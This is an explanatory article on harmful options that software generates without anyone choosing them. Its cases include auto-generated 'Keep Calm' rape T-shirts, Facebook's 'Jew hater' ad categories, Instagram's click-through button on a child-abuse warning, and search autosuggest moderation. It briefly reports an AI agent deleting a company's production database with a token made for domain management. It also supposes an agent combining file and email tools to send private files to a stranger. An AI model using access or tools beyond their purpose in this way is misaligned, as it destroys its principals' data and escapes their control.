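# Harmful options that automated systems offer without anyone having decided to offer them

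## What does it mean for a system to offer an option nobody decided on?

Most software gives its users something to choose from. A cash machine shows a few withdrawal amounts, an online shop lists products, a search box suggests queries as the user types, and an advertising platform sells access to groups of users sorted by trait or interest. An option is anything a system lets someone pick or do. The option list is everything the system offers at a given time, whether or not anyone has seen the whole list. The chooser can also be a program. An AI agent, for example, is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and it picks its next action from the tools available to it.

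Someone at the bank wrote the cash machine's menu by hand, so at least in principle a person decided that it should offer £50 and not £45. Long lists of options are seldom written this way, because they have too many entries for staff to type. Instead, software takes in data and turns each item, or each combination of items, into an entry. These entries are generated options, and people decide only on the rule that produces them. Most generated options are useful or merely silly, but some are harmful, and when a harmful one is discovered, the organisation may be unable to find anyone who chose to offer it.

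### From source data to use

People make decisions at every step between the raw data and the finished option, only not the decision one would look for afterwards.

The options come from source data, such as a dictionary, the text people type into their profiles, a log of past searches or the set of commands an online service accepts. Someone picks the source, often because it is large, and its size also means that nobody reads all of it. A generator, which is a rule, script or model, then turns the data into options. Its author decides what counts as a valid option, usually by formal criteria such as length, spelling or a minimum number of users, and a phrase that recommends murder can meet all of these.

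A filter may then remove some entries. A blocklist removes named items, so it catches only what somebody thought of in advance. An allowlist admits only named items, which is safer, but somebody has to name every one, and that loses much of the benefit of using a generator. Leaving out the filter is also a decision, though nobody may have thought of it as one.

The system then displays the options that remain, in a layout and ranking that designers have chosen. A few popular options appear constantly. The rest make up the long tail, the very many options that each get little use, so staff seldom look at them. The first person to read one of these may well be the customer who can act on it. When an AI agent calls a tool without anyone having to confirm the call, it may be that no person reads the option at all.

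The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. In 1988, Donald Norman, writing about design, narrowed it to the actions a person can readily perceive. Many options in the long tail are affordances in Gibson's sense long before people can readily perceive them, as Norman's sense requires.

### The Solid Gold Bomb T-shirts

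A small case from 2013 shows every step by which a system comes to offer an option nobody decided on. That March, someone browsing Amazon's marketplace found a T-shirt that read "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot". Others in the series had slogans encouraging hitting, knifing or killing "her". The seller, Solid Gold Bomb, was a company of about six people in Worcester, Massachusetts. The slogans parodied the British wartime poster "Keep Calm and Carry On". The founder, Michael Fowler, posted an apology with his account of how the shirts came about, which Junkee's *These ‘Keep Calm And Hit Her’ T-Shirts Aren’t Going Over Well* reprinted in full.

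Fowler started with 202,000 words from computer dictionaries and lists of verbs. He cut these to around 1,100, and then to slightly more than 700, because the words had to be short enough and the result had to look like the original poster. A script joined the words to 16 endings such as "On", "Off", "Him" and "Her", set each slogan on a picture of a shirt and wrote the product data. The company printed a shirt only when somebody ordered it, so the offensive ones never physically existed. Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE A LOT* (2013) passed on a reconstruction by the writer Pete Ashton, who had guessed from the outside at much the same process, a loop that took a verb, added an ending, made a mock-up image and submitted it to Amazon with a stock description.

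Seven hundred words combined with 16 endings give 11,200 slogans. According to The Verge's *Amazon pulls T-shirts promoting rape and violence that seller claims were auto-generated*, one of the shirts came in 29 colours and six sizes, which makes 174 versions of a single slogan. If every slogan came in all 174 versions (an assumption, for illustration), the series alone would contain about 1.95 million products. Fowler put the number of combinations "well into the millions", and CNNMoney's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013) reported that the program had expanded the whole catalogue from 1,000 designs to more than 10 million. If one person could read a design every two seconds, a generous assumption, reading 10 million would take some 5,500 hours, or well over two years of full-time work.

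Before they were multiplied into products, the words and slogans were few enough to read. At the same two seconds each, the 700 words take under half an hour and the 11,200 slogans just over six hours. The size of the catalogue therefore explains why nobody read the products, but not why nobody read the words. Junkee asked why "rape" had survived when Fowler was cutting the list. His statement has no good answer, since he gives only length and look as criteria for the last cut and none for the earlier one. Reading the word list would not have caught everything, because ordinary words such as "hit" and "her" can be offensive together. Fowler himself wrote that words were offensive "both individually and in combination".

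Reading the entries would also not have saved the firm money at any stage. As Boing Boing noted, it cost nothing to create a design, submit it or have Amazon host it, so nobody lost money on a design that never sold. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* added that such a business only needs its generator to produce a slogan people want now and then. A company that prints stock in advance has to pay for each design, and whoever approves the spending is likely to look at it. Printing on demand removed that approval step. Fowler wrote that the firm would have pulled the series at once if any of the shirts had sold, which implies that its first check came after the sale. By his account, the shirts had been online for a year.

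Amazon did not stop them either. ChannelX (2013), a trade news site for online sellers, wrote that it was close to impossible for a marketplace to vet every item that third parties list, and that the most one could expect was a keyword filter and quick removal. That seems fair, but a keyword filter would have caught the worst of these shirts.

It is reasonable to wonder how far to believe Fowler, since nearly all of this comes from him and his business was collapsing. Two outlets raised points about how the slogans were made, but neither point is strong. The Verge observed that the "Keep Calm" shirts remaining on the company's site all ended in "on", and could not tell how "Hit Her" had come about. Junkee took the lack of "him" versions as a hint of human involvement. But the company was deleting designs while reporters were counting them, and "Him" is among the endings Fowler listed. The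 surviving shirts also included "Wet On" and "Avert On", which a script would readily produce but a person trying to make a joke would not. The slogans were very probably generated, though only Fowler could know whether he ever saw the word "rape" on a list of 1,100.

Amazon first took down all of the company's products. It let Fowler back three weeks later, but orders had fallen from 400 a day to 100. The company closed in June. Fowler told CNNMoney, "It's my fault."

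### What makes an option unchosen

An unchosen option is one that no person decided to offer to the party who can now use it. Fowler's shirts qualify because the definition applies to individual listings, and he didn't decide on those, although in a sense he decided to offer the shirts when he chose to list whatever the script produced. Someone who sets up a generator and never looks at its output may still deserve a great deal of blame for the options it offers.

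The words "to the party who can now use it" are there because an option that someone created deliberately can still reach the wrong people. If engineers write a command for themselves and a stranger finds it exposed, nobody decided to offer it to the stranger. The word "now" is there because an option can stop being unchosen, as happens when someone at a company knows about an entry and leaves it up. Junkee reported that after Amazon took down the "rape" shirts, Solid Gold Bomb went on selling the others until enough complaints came in.

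Such options arise in four ways, and one case can involve several of them.

- A generator creates the entry, as with the audience of "Jew haters" that advertisers could buy on Facebook and that, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters*, an algorithm had created.
- Access made for one purpose carries over to another: Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported in April 2026 that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database using a token created for managing web domains.
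- Harmless options combine into a harmful one, so that an agent with one tool for reading private files and another for sending email is able to post the files to a stranger.
- Two parties each leave a check to the other, as when Solid Gold Bomb listed shirts it had not read on a marketplace that had not read them either.

Several other problems can look to an outsider like options nobody decided on, and one investigation of Instagram includes examples of each. *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes how the platform helped buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material find one another. Instagram lets a person run several linked accounts, and sellers used this to name "backup" accounts where followers could find them after a ban. The sellers were misusing an option that someone had chosen to offer, and whoever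 made that choice can be asked whether the benefit of multiple accounts justifies the harm.

The reporters also learned from Meta, which owns Instagram, that a software glitch had kept a substantial portion of user reports from being processed. This was an ordinary bug. The code didn't do what its programmers intended, and fixing it meant making it do so. A generator that produces a harmful option, however, is usually working as written. Fowler called his shirts "a computer error", but by his own account the script correctly joined the words and endings he gave it.

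Ranking is harder to separate from offering options. Researchers' test accounts that followed a handful of Instagram's recommendations soon filled with content that sexualised children. The harm came from what the system showed people, and nobody had to select it from a menu. A row of accounts marked "suggested for you" is a borderline case, since the user does pick from it. Instagram's search autofill clearly does offer options. The company had blocked searches for the name of a file-transfer service notorious for abuse material, but the search box kept suggesting variations of the name. When staff tried to disable those, new variations appeared within days.

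### A hard case: "See results anyway"

The same investigation found an option that should not count as unchosen, because somebody had to write the button for it. When people searched Instagram for certain terms, a pop-up warned them that "These results may contain images of child sexual abuse" and that producing and viewing such material causes extreme harm to children. The pop-up had two buttons, "Get resources" and "See results anyway". Stanford Internet Observatory researchers, who studied the accounts that sell this material in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, provided a screenshot of it. Horwitz and Blunt wrote that Instagram removed the second button after the *Journal* asked about it, and that the company "declined to say why it had offered the option".

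Meta did not explain the option at first. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that same June, but the company gave no substantive answer to nine of his 11 requests, including every question on the warning screen, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Judiciary, Commerce Committee Leaders Want Answers From Meta on ‘Pedophile Network’ Story* (2024). According to The Verge's summary in *Zuckerberg’s experience in Congress shows through in a testy exchange*, Zuckerberg told the Senate on 31 January 2024 that the option existed because the warnings can in some cases be wrong.

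In April, Meta gave a fuller explanation in written answers to the Judiciary Committee (Meta, 2024). It said it shows such screens for several kinds of search, including those related to suicide, eating disorders and illicit drugs, and for harmless terms as well as terms that break its rules. An advocacy group, for instance, may use a suspect hashtag to raise awareness. Meta said the click-through button was meant to let people reach permitted content, and that it did not expect or intend the results to contain anything else. It had removed the button from the child-safety screen "to eliminate any ambiguity".

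Zuckerberg gave a slightly different reason. He spoke about mistaken warnings, while the written answer was about warnings that Meta knowingly placed on innocent terms. The two explanations are compatible, but both came months after the event, and they are not evidence that anyone had these reasons in mind when the button was added.

The button may have ended up on this screen without anyone deciding to put it there. Meta describes a general practice, and the button makes sense on a warning about eating disorders, where the searcher may want to read about recovery. It could have come along with the template when a team reused that screen for child abuse. But someone wrote the sentence about images of child sexual abuse specifically for this screen, and it is hard to see how that person, or whoever approved the wording, could have missed the button underneath.

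The case that nobody decided is stronger for the individual search terms. The button offered the results for one particular query, and Horwitz and Blunt wrote that Instagram's own algorithms had identified the terms as suspect. If software compiled the list of terms, then a person designed the button but nobody decided to offer the results for any given term. The senators asked how Meta had selected the terms and how often users had clicked through. Meta's answer doesn't include the list, the selection method or any counts.

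On the public evidence, the button was most likely a deliberate choice. Meta has given a reason for it and has never claimed that it appeared by accident, but its written answer says "we" throughout and identifies no person or team. An organisation may have formally approved an option without disclosing who did so, and an outsider cannot distinguish that from a case in which nobody decided if the organisation stays silent. One could support the claim that nobody decided by showing that the option came from a generator or a reused template, or that two teams each relied on the other. The Senate letter of February 2024 asked Meta to preserve its documents on the development of the warning screen, including product roadmaps, and those records could show whether anyone decided to offer the button.

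## How did Facebook come to sell advertisers an audience of "Jew haters"?

Facebook makes its money by selling advertisers access to groups of its users. In 2017, an advertiser could buy this access in a few minutes on a web page by picking targeting categories, each a set of users with a trait or interest in common, setting a budget and submitting the ad. That September, one of the categories on sale was "Jew hater". Reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, got a tip about it, looked it up and bought ads aimed at the people in it. They published what they had typed and the numbers they got back, so readers can follow the purchase step by step.

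### From profile box to audience

Facebook profiles had boxes for employer, education, field of study and job title, where people could write anything. Facebook let advertisers use these answers to choose who saw their ads. In a post that MarTech's *Facebook will add ‘more human review’ of ad-targeting options* reprinted in full, Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, said Facebook did this because businesses, especially small ones, wanted to find customers for specific products. For example, a firm that makes dental instruments could advertise to everyone who had entered "dentistry".

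Software took the answers from people's profiles and turned each into a category of the people who had written it. Nobody had to enter "dentistry" on a list, and "Jew hater" became a category in the same way. Facebook confirmed in *Updates to Our Ad Targeting*, a statement issued after the story broke, that offensive answers about education and employers had shown up as audiences.

One person's profile answer was evidently enough to create a category for advertisers. "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" had a single member, who probably never knew that filling in a profile had added an option to Facebook's ad menu. Some of the people who wrote such things were presumably joking. Slate's *Facebook’s Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond “Jew Haters”* (2017) found a "Nazi Elementary School" among the schools, and 123 people who gave "Ku-Klux-Klan" as their employer.

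To find categories like these, buyers typed into a search box and the tool suggested matches. When ProPublica's reporters typed "jew h", it suggested "How to burn Jews" and "History of 'why jews ruin the world'". Neither phrase begins with those letters, so the tool must have matched on more than the start of a phrase. Typing "Hitler" brought up "Hitler did nothing wrong". A buyer browsing tens of thousands of categories would almost never come across one with two members, but the search box showed it to buyers who typed something close to it.

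The last step was Facebook's review of the ad itself. ProPublica spent $30 on three ads, each promoting one of its own articles or posts, and Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes. They reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks, plus 13 likes, shares or comments. The approval screen showed the category "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for anti-Semitism, and the reporters bought the other two ads to confirm that this was the same category. Apparently some part of Facebook's software had already linked the phrase to the topic of anti-Semitism. A filter could have used that link to stop the category from being offered to advertisers, but evidently none did.

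### The minimum audience size

The reporters' only obstacle was that the "Jew hater" category had fewer people than Facebook's tool required. The ad could go to anyone in at least one of the selected categories, so the reporters kept adding categories until the tool accepted the audience size.

| Category | Type | People | Total so far, if nobody is in two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jew hater" | field of study | 2,274 | 2,274 |
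| "How to burn Jews" | field of study | 2 | 2,276 |
| "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" | field of study | 1 | 2,277 |
| "Hitler did nothing wrong" | field of study | 15 | 2,292 |
| "German Schutzstaffel" (the SS) | employer | 3,194 | 5,486 |
| "Nazi Party" | employer | 2,449 | 7,935 |
| National Democratic Party of Germany | interest | 194,600 | 202,535 |

The tool rejected the first category alone, then the first four together, then the first six. Those six hateful groups contained at most 7,935 people in total. The reporters then added everyone with an interest in the National Democratic Party, a far-right German party, and the tool rated the selection "great!". The final audience still included all six hateful groups, but the party's group made up about 96% of it, or slightly more if any of the groups overlapped.

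The rule did make the purchase less precise. If Facebook had shown the ads evenly across an audience of this make-up, only about 230 of the 5,897 people reached would have come from the six hateful groups. The test showed that the categories were for sale, but the true figure is unknown because Facebook doesn't spread ads evenly and the other two ads used different combinations. A recruiter for a far-right group might not mind the dilution, since people interested in a far-right party are worth reaching too.

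This kind of minimum may exist to stop advertisers from singling out one identifiable person, and adding a large group to the audience serves that purpose well enough. The minimum doesn't screen what the groups are called. Applying it to each category separately would not have helped much either. A minimum of 100 people would have removed the three smallest groups, but removing all six would have required a minimum above 3,194, which would also have stopped advertisers from targeting every small employer and unusual field of study.

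In practice the rule also led the tool to propose more groups. For "Jew hater" it suggested adding "Second Amendment", which would have brought the audience to 119,000. ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and anti-Semites, though nobody outside Facebook could check that. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (February 2019) gives a clearer example. Its reporter tried to advertise to fans of Skrewdriver, a neo-Nazi punk band. The band had only 2,120 fans on record, so the tool prompted the reporter to add more groups and recommended Thor Steinar, a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazis. The next recommendations included "Nationalism" and the German word for refugees. The tool also recommended "NPD Group", which might mean either the German party that ProPublica had used or an American market research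 firm. Facebook looked into it and said that the people in that group were interested in the research firm.

### Other categories, and the missing date

Facebook removed the categories that ProPublica had named, but others remained. About an hour after the story came out, Slate built an audience from 18 more hateful categories, with fewer than 1,000 people in all. It was again too small for the tool, so Slate added the same German party, and Facebook approved a $20 ad one minute later. ProPublica had searched for "Muslim haters" without finding it, but when Slate typed "Kill Mus", the tool offered "Kill Muslim radicals". Searching for one phrase evidently reveals little about what else is on the list. The audience figures are also rough. Slate's whole audience came to 135,000, but the party alone had added 194,600 in ProPublica's test. A different choice of countries could explain this, but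 neither account settles it. After Slate's test, Facebook stopped offering advertisers any of the four kinds of self-reported profile answer.

How long the hateful categories had been there is still unclear. In 2016, for a story about what Facebook knows of its users, ProPublica had downloaded a list of more than 29,000 categories from the ad-buying portal, and none were anti-Semitic. The reporters could not tell whether they had missed part of the list or Facebook had added the categories later, and a spokesman did not answer when they asked. The download may well have been incomplete. Facebook described most of the categories in it as coming from clicks on pages and ads, whereas the hateful ones came from profile boxes. People had presumably been writing offensive things in those boxes for years, so the useful date would be when Facebook first offered the answers to advertisers. A launch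 usually has a team and someone who approved it, and knowing the date would at least make it possible to ask who they were.

### Facebook's explanations

Facebook first said that an algorithm had generated the categories, but it had changed its explanation by the evening of Thursday, 14 September 2017. According to CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*, a statement on the company's behalf said that users may have typed such descriptions into their profiles, which would then appear to advertisers, "but there's no algorithm involved".

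Whether copying a phrase from a profile into a menu counts as an algorithm depends mostly on how the word is defined. Either way, the process generated options, and nobody was looking at what it produced. The statement is less defensible as an account of how a buyer got to the category, because the software did more than copy phrases. It completed the phrase "jew h", proposed "Second Amendment" and renamed the category in Polish.

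Sandberg's post followed on 20 September, a date that Jenkins (2017), in *Read Sheryl Sandberg’s Full Letter Addressing Facebook’s ‘Jew-Haters’ Ad Scandal*, gives. She wrote that "because these terms were used so infrequently, we did not discover this" until ProPublica pointed it out. The company had never intended or anticipated such a use, "and that is on us", and it had not found the problem itself, which was "also on us". (What this admission implies about blame is a question for a later section.)

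Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told ProPublica that use of these audiences was "not common or widespread". That leaves open whether anyone besides reporters had bought them, and ProPublica noted in a follow-up that Facebook's public statement identified no advertisers. Rare use would explain why no complaint had reached Facebook, but not why Facebook hadn't found the terms itself. It held the complete list and could have searched it for the word "Nazi", however few members each entry had.

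Sandberg promised that Facebook would clarify its policies and enforce them more tightly, have people review more of the new targeting options, and set up a programme for reporting abuse of the ad system. Staff had also gone through the existing profile terms by hand, and Facebook put back about 5,000 of the most common, such as "nurse" and "teacher". In effect, Facebook replaced an open-ended generator with an allowlist for the profile boxes. In the post, Sandberg did not say that staff had read the separate, much larger list of interests that Facebook inferred from what people did on the site.

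In early November 2018, days after a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, the news site The Intercept bought ads aimed at a ready-made category from that list, "white genocide conspiracy theory". The theory had apparently motivated the killer. Memex 1.1's *How Facebook’s advertising machine enables ‘custom audiences’ that include anti-semites*, a blog post that quotes The Intercept's article, gives Facebook's definition of the group as people who "have expressed an interest or like pages related to" the theory. The group had 168,000 members. According to Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"*, some 157,000 of them lived outside the United States, mostly in Africa and Asia, and it was unclear how many were bots. A BBC report preserved in News Sniffer's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'* added that The Intercept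 had named its campaign "White Supremacy - Test" and that, by The Intercept's account, a member of Facebook's advertising staff had approved it by hand.

This time Osborne told reporters that both software and human reviewers had helped create the category, but that "any newly added interests are ultimately approved by people". In the same statement, which the NZ Herald printed, he said that Facebook was "ultimately responsible for the segments we make available". He confirmed that marketers had used the category, but only for reasonable purposes such as promoting news coverage.

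If people approve every new interest, somebody at Facebook may have seen "white genocide conspiracy theory" and approved it. In that case a person chose to offer the option, however it began. A reviewer with a long list might have approved it without much thought because the name sounds like an encyclopaedia heading and labels the idea a conspiracy theory. But Osborne spoke of "newly added" interests, and this one could have been older than the review. He also said that it never should have been in the system, but he did not say who had approved it or when, so his statement does not establish that anyone did.

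The Los Angeles Times found more such categories three months later. Facebook had blocked obvious search terms such as "Nazi", "Hitler" and "Holocaust", but it still listed nearly 95,000 users as interested in Heinrich Himmler and 117,150 as interested in Josef Mengele. The Mengele figure grew by almost 10,000 while the reporter was working on the story. For $25, the newspaper's ads reached 4,153 people in a day. Facebook said that it had generated the categories automatically from users' activity, and admitted that its reviewers should have removed them. It added that a separate team checks the ads themselves, and that the newspaper's ads would not have raised concern because they showed only the word "test" or its logo. A division like this also fits the 2017 case, in which Facebook approved harmless ads for hateful audiences.

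### A category with 78 million people

By 2020, rarity no longer did much to explain Facebook's harmful ad categories. That April, while Mark Zuckerberg was promising to fight misinformation about COVID-19, The Markup, another non-profit newsroom, found that Facebook offered advertisers an audience of more than 78 million people interested in "pseudoscience". The Markup bought an ad aimed at them, which Facebook approved, and a second on Instagram, which was approved in minutes. Facebook removed the category after The Markup asked about it.

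"Pseudoscience" is also the one category here with a known history. ProPublica's data from late 2016 already contained it, along with "Chemtrail conspiracy theory", "New World Order (conspiracy theory)" and "Vaccine controversies". By 2020 those three had gone from the ad tool and "Pseudoscience" was still there. Someone at Facebook had probably gone through categories of this type and removed some of them, so the survivor may have been a deliberate choice. It would not be an absurd one, because people interested in pseudoscience include those who enjoy debunking it, and a publisher of sceptical books would want to reach them. (How well deleting categories works in general is a matter for a later section.)

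The Markup's reporter also received an ad for a hat that was supposed to protect the head from mobile phone radiation. According to Facebook's label, the hat's maker, Lambs, was trying to reach people interested in pseudoscience. Lambs's chief executive replied that the company had never selected that group and that Facebook had done so on its own. If that is right, software matched the hat with that audience without anyone at either company choosing it.

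### Google and Twitter in 2017

Other reporters tried hateful terms on Google and Twitter within a day or so of ProPublica's story. Google's advertisers target people by the phrases they search for. In BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases*, a reporter typed "why do jews ruin everything" into Google's ad tool and got 77 further suggestions, including "jewish parasites". The resulting ads appeared 17 times before Google disabled all but one of the phrases. BuzzFeed's set-up may be partly to blame, because the tool drew its suggestions from the web page that the ad linked to as well as from search trends, and BuzzFeed had picked a news story containing relevant language so that Google would accept the ad. Google said that it had failed to catch all of the offensive suggestions and turned them off, and didn't blame the set-up. BuzzFeed also pointed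 out that Google's system is harder to police than Facebook's, because Facebook offers a catalogue, however long, while people can type anything into a search engine.

Twitter's numbers were far larger. The Daily Beast's *Twitter Says It Fixed ‘Bug’ That Let Marketers Target People* reported an audience of 18.6 million for the keyword "Nazi". But Twitter counted people who had searched for a word, tweeted it or engaged with tweets containing it, which would include many people denouncing Nazis. The company said that the offensive terms had been on its blocklist for years and that a bug, since fixed, had let a few campaigns through. If so, Twitter had decided against offering these audiences, and this was an ordinary malfunction rather than an option nobody had chosen. The fix was incomplete at best, since the BBC could still aim an ad at the keyword "neo-Nazi" in January 2020, with an estimated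 audience of 67,000 to 81,000, according to PinkNews' *Twitter apologises for allowing ads to be targeted at homophobes and neo-Nazis* (2020).

### Ad audiences in 2025 and 2026

Advertisers can still buy access to sensitive audiences, though the recent examples have more to do with health, money and work than with hate. In February 2025, Wired reported that advertisers could use Google's ad system to reach people with chronic illnesses, people in financial distress and "decision makers" in national security. The blog Pluralistic (2025) relayed the findings and noted that Google does not offer these categories itself. Other companies supply them through Google's system. A data company may well have assembled a list of national security officials on purpose, because somebody would pay for it. If so, someone outside Google did decide to offer the option, and the problem is that the seller and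 the marketplace each left the checking to the other, as they did with the T-shirts.

Google warns in its policy *Restricted targeting in personalised advertising* that audiences put together by advertisers "may inadvertently contain sensitive user signals". Such audiences include uploaded customer lists, according to the trade site PPC Land. Google says it automatically keeps these signals out of its own predefined audiences, which are the only ones advertisers may use to promote something in a sensitive category. As worded, the restriction depends on what the ad promotes, so it would not by itself stop a shoe seller from using a customer list that happens to single out people with an illness.

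Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, has been shortening its list of interests. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that Meta has said the options it removed were little used, too granular or on topics people might find sensitive. In another round, which began in October 2025, Meta was merging interests into broader ones, so that "Animal ethics", for instance, became part of "Animal rights", according to Jain (2025) in *Introducing Graph API v24.0 and Marketing API v24.0*. Campaigns that still used the old options would stop running by 15 January 2026. Meta had also begun to block custom audiences, which advertisers build from their own data, if they suggested a health condition such as diabetes or a financial status such as "high income".

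The interests that remain on the list also matter less than they did. In 2021 Meta introduced a setting that let its software show an ad to people outside the chosen interests if this was likely to improve results. Jon Loomer, a consultant who follows Meta's ad tools, reports in *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)* that by the end of that year, advertisers who wanted sales or app use could no longer turn the setting off, and that Meta has since extended this to most other goals. He writes that an advertiser's chosen interests are now "almost always used as suggestions". Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, a technical page updated in June 2026, lists 21 campaign goals for which the expansion is always on, including clicks, app installs and store visits. Limits on location, age and gender still hold, as do exclusions.

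Meta has also made automated selection the default for the audience as a whole. Since June 2025, new sets of ads created through the company's programming interface get the automated audience unless the request turns it off, and in some cases the request must explicitly turn it on or off (Meta, 2025). Meta extended this to ads for housing, jobs and financial products in July 2026 (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). In 2016, ProPublica had managed to buy a housing ad that excluded Black, Hispanic and Asian American users.

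With automated selection, the advertiser supplies an ad and a goal, and software chooses who sees the ad. The resulting audience has no name and appears on no menu, so it isn't an option in the sense used here, and the problem becomes one of ranking. It could still be a harmful audience. If an anti-Semitic ad got past review and anti-Semites were the people most likely to click on it, software that maximises clicks would tend to show it to them, much as Facebook's software apparently found the readers for a radiation-proof hat. Outsiders would struggle to show that this had happened. ProPublica could type "jew h" and see what came up, but reporters can't search for an audience that has no label.

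## How do search boxes come to suggest harmful searches?

Outsiders can check a search box more easily than an advertising system, because anyone can type a few words and read what comes up. In 2013 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, used this in an advertising campaign that showed real search suggestions, including "women should be slaves" and "women cannot be trusted". These phrases came from users' searches, not from anyone at a search engine, and software then suggested them to people who typed the first two words.

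Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) cite the campaign as an example in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*. All five worked at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, and could draw on Bing's search logs. Such accounts from inside a search company are rare, because search companies mostly keep their methods secret to avoid helping people get around them.

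### From search log to suggestion

A search engine logs the queries people submit. When someone starts typing, software finds past queries that match the text so far, ranks them by how likely the person is to want each one, drops those that a filter catches and displays the top few. It repeats this as the person types more.

Search boxes rank suggestions mainly by how often people have searched for them. Google's help page on its "autocomplete predictions" lists language, location, trending interest in a query and the user's own past searches as other factors. According to the page, autocomplete may also predict words and phrases from "word patterns found across the web", so some suggestions may be queries that nobody has submitted.

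The source data here is the log of past queries, and the generator is the software that matches and ranks them. The people who wrote those queries did not mean to offer them to anyone, and most presumably thought they were asking a question in private.

### What a few dozen searches can do

Suppose a search box has no filter and shows the three most frequent matches. The figures below are made up, and Orvalians are the people of an imaginary island.

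| Past query | Searches last month | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| "teachers are underpaid" | 12,000 | yes |
| "teachers are leaving" | 9,000 | yes |
| "teachers are heroes" | 7,000 | yes |
| "teachers are scum" | 600 | no |
| "orvalians are scum" | 30 | yes |
| "orvalians are from where" | 12 | yes |
| "orvalians are good sailors" | 8 | yes |

People search for the insult about teachers 20 times as often as the one about Orvalians, yet only the one about Orvalians appears as a suggestion. So few people search for Orvalians that 30 hostile searches are enough to put the insult at the top of the list. Requiring a minimum of 50 searches would keep the insult out, but it would also remove every other suggestion about Orvalians, and people looking up something obscure may most need help with the wording.

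Hazen and colleagues use the term "data void" for topics that few people search for and that reputable sources do not cover. Because reputable sources are missing, someone who clicks the suggestion may find little besides material by people who hate Orvalians.

Planting a suggestion in such a gap takes few searches. If 31 people each searched once for "orvalians are thieves", that query would become the top suggestion. Doing the same for teachers would take 12,001 searches. Real search engines presumably discount some suspicious bursts of searches, but some businesses sell ways to get past these defences. Hazen and colleagues cite a 2018 study that looked at suggestions for 14 million common opening phrases and estimated that about 0.5% showed signs of manipulation by promoters. The businesses involved ranged from home services to lending and gambling. The rate could well be higher for rare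 phrases, which have less competition.

Showing a suggestion can also keep it on display. Each person who clicks it out of curiosity submits the query again, which pushes the query up the ranking unless the search engine leaves such clicks out of its counts.

It is often hard to tell whether anyone planted a given suggestion. Hazen and colleagues plotted 18 months of Google searches about two polarising Americans, the congresswoman Maxine Waters and the television host Tucker Carlson. Insulting queries typically spiked when either of them received unfavourable news coverage, and often outnumbered neutral ones. A system that ranks suggestions by recent search counts would promote the insults until the spike fell outside the period it counts. Trolls may have organised some of these searches, but many may have come from people who were simply angry.

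### Defining, finding and removing bad suggestions

Before a company can filter suggestions, it has to decide which ones are bad. Hazen and colleagues found no standard definition. Their own covers anything unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory or biased, and anything that promotes deceit, misinformation or other harmful content. Applying it still takes a lot of judgement. "Black and tan" is a beer cocktail in the United States, but in Ireland it refers to a brutal force sent to suppress the independence movement. "Serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory if that person isn't one. People have sued over suggestions that called them frauds, and a later section covers the rulings. "Was Woodrow Wilson a racist" is a reasonable question about a dead president, but the same words about a private individual would not be.

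Finding the bad suggestions is the step that earlier research had, in the Microsoft researchers' view, surprisingly neglected. Companies combined several methods, often in an ad hoc way:

- Users report suggestions, which gets those particular ones removed quickly but favours the most glaring cases.
- Red teams, meaning people whose job is to look for weaknesses, try to provoke bad suggestions before the public sees them.
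- Staff turn known examples into templates, such as a name followed by "is a", and read the most common ways in which people complete them.
- Software looks for queries that lead to similar clicks as known bad ones, or picks out borderline queries for people to label.
- Software checks where a query leads, since even an innocent phrase is a bad suggestion if its results are pornography or malware.

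Templates and searches for similar queries start from examples already known to be bad, so they tend to miss harmful suggestions that don't resemble those examples. User reports can catch suggestions that the automatic checks missed, but only if people find the reporting link. Jhaver, in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), interviewed 20 regular search engine users, who all agreed that these links are hard to find.

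Removing harmful suggestions is also difficult. A blocklist that contains "scum" blocks the insult but also "what is pond scum". A machine-learning filter that uses the whole query catches more harmful suggestions but also wrongly removes more harmless ones, such as "prince william trash", which is probably about refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. People can also get an insult past a filter by misspelling it, and researchers found "eediot" in Bing's logs.

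When a filter removes a suggestion, the next one in the ranking takes its place, and it may be just as bad. A search engine can therefore use an "N-strike rule", which shows no suggestions at all if the unfiltered list for an opening phrase has N or more bad queries near the top. In 2020 neither Google nor Bing suggested anything after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

When some suggestions remain after filtering, they can be oddly positive. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure. Before filtering, the suggestions describe the person as a liar, a joke, evil, a moron, wrong and dumb. Afterwards they are "back", "right", "awesome", "king", "great" and "from where". Every query on the new list is harmless, but a user could reasonably suspect that the company supports this politician. The company could address this by removing praise as well as abuse.

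The paper describes the situation in July 2020 and gives no error rates for Bing's own filter. Some of the problems it covers are probably easier now, since a current language model would have little trouble with "pond scum" or Prince William County. Better software doesn't settle editorial questions, such as whether to suggest an offensive query while it is in the news.

Language models can also write the suggestions. *AmazonQAC* (2024), a paper introducing a large autocomplete dataset, compared a model with a plain list of popular queries. Without the person's recent searches, the model included the right query among its ten suggestions 32% of the time, compared with 34% for the list. Models have improved considerably since then. A model that writes suggestions can offer a query that is not in the search log, so staff cannot find it by reading the log.

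### When the typed words make the difference

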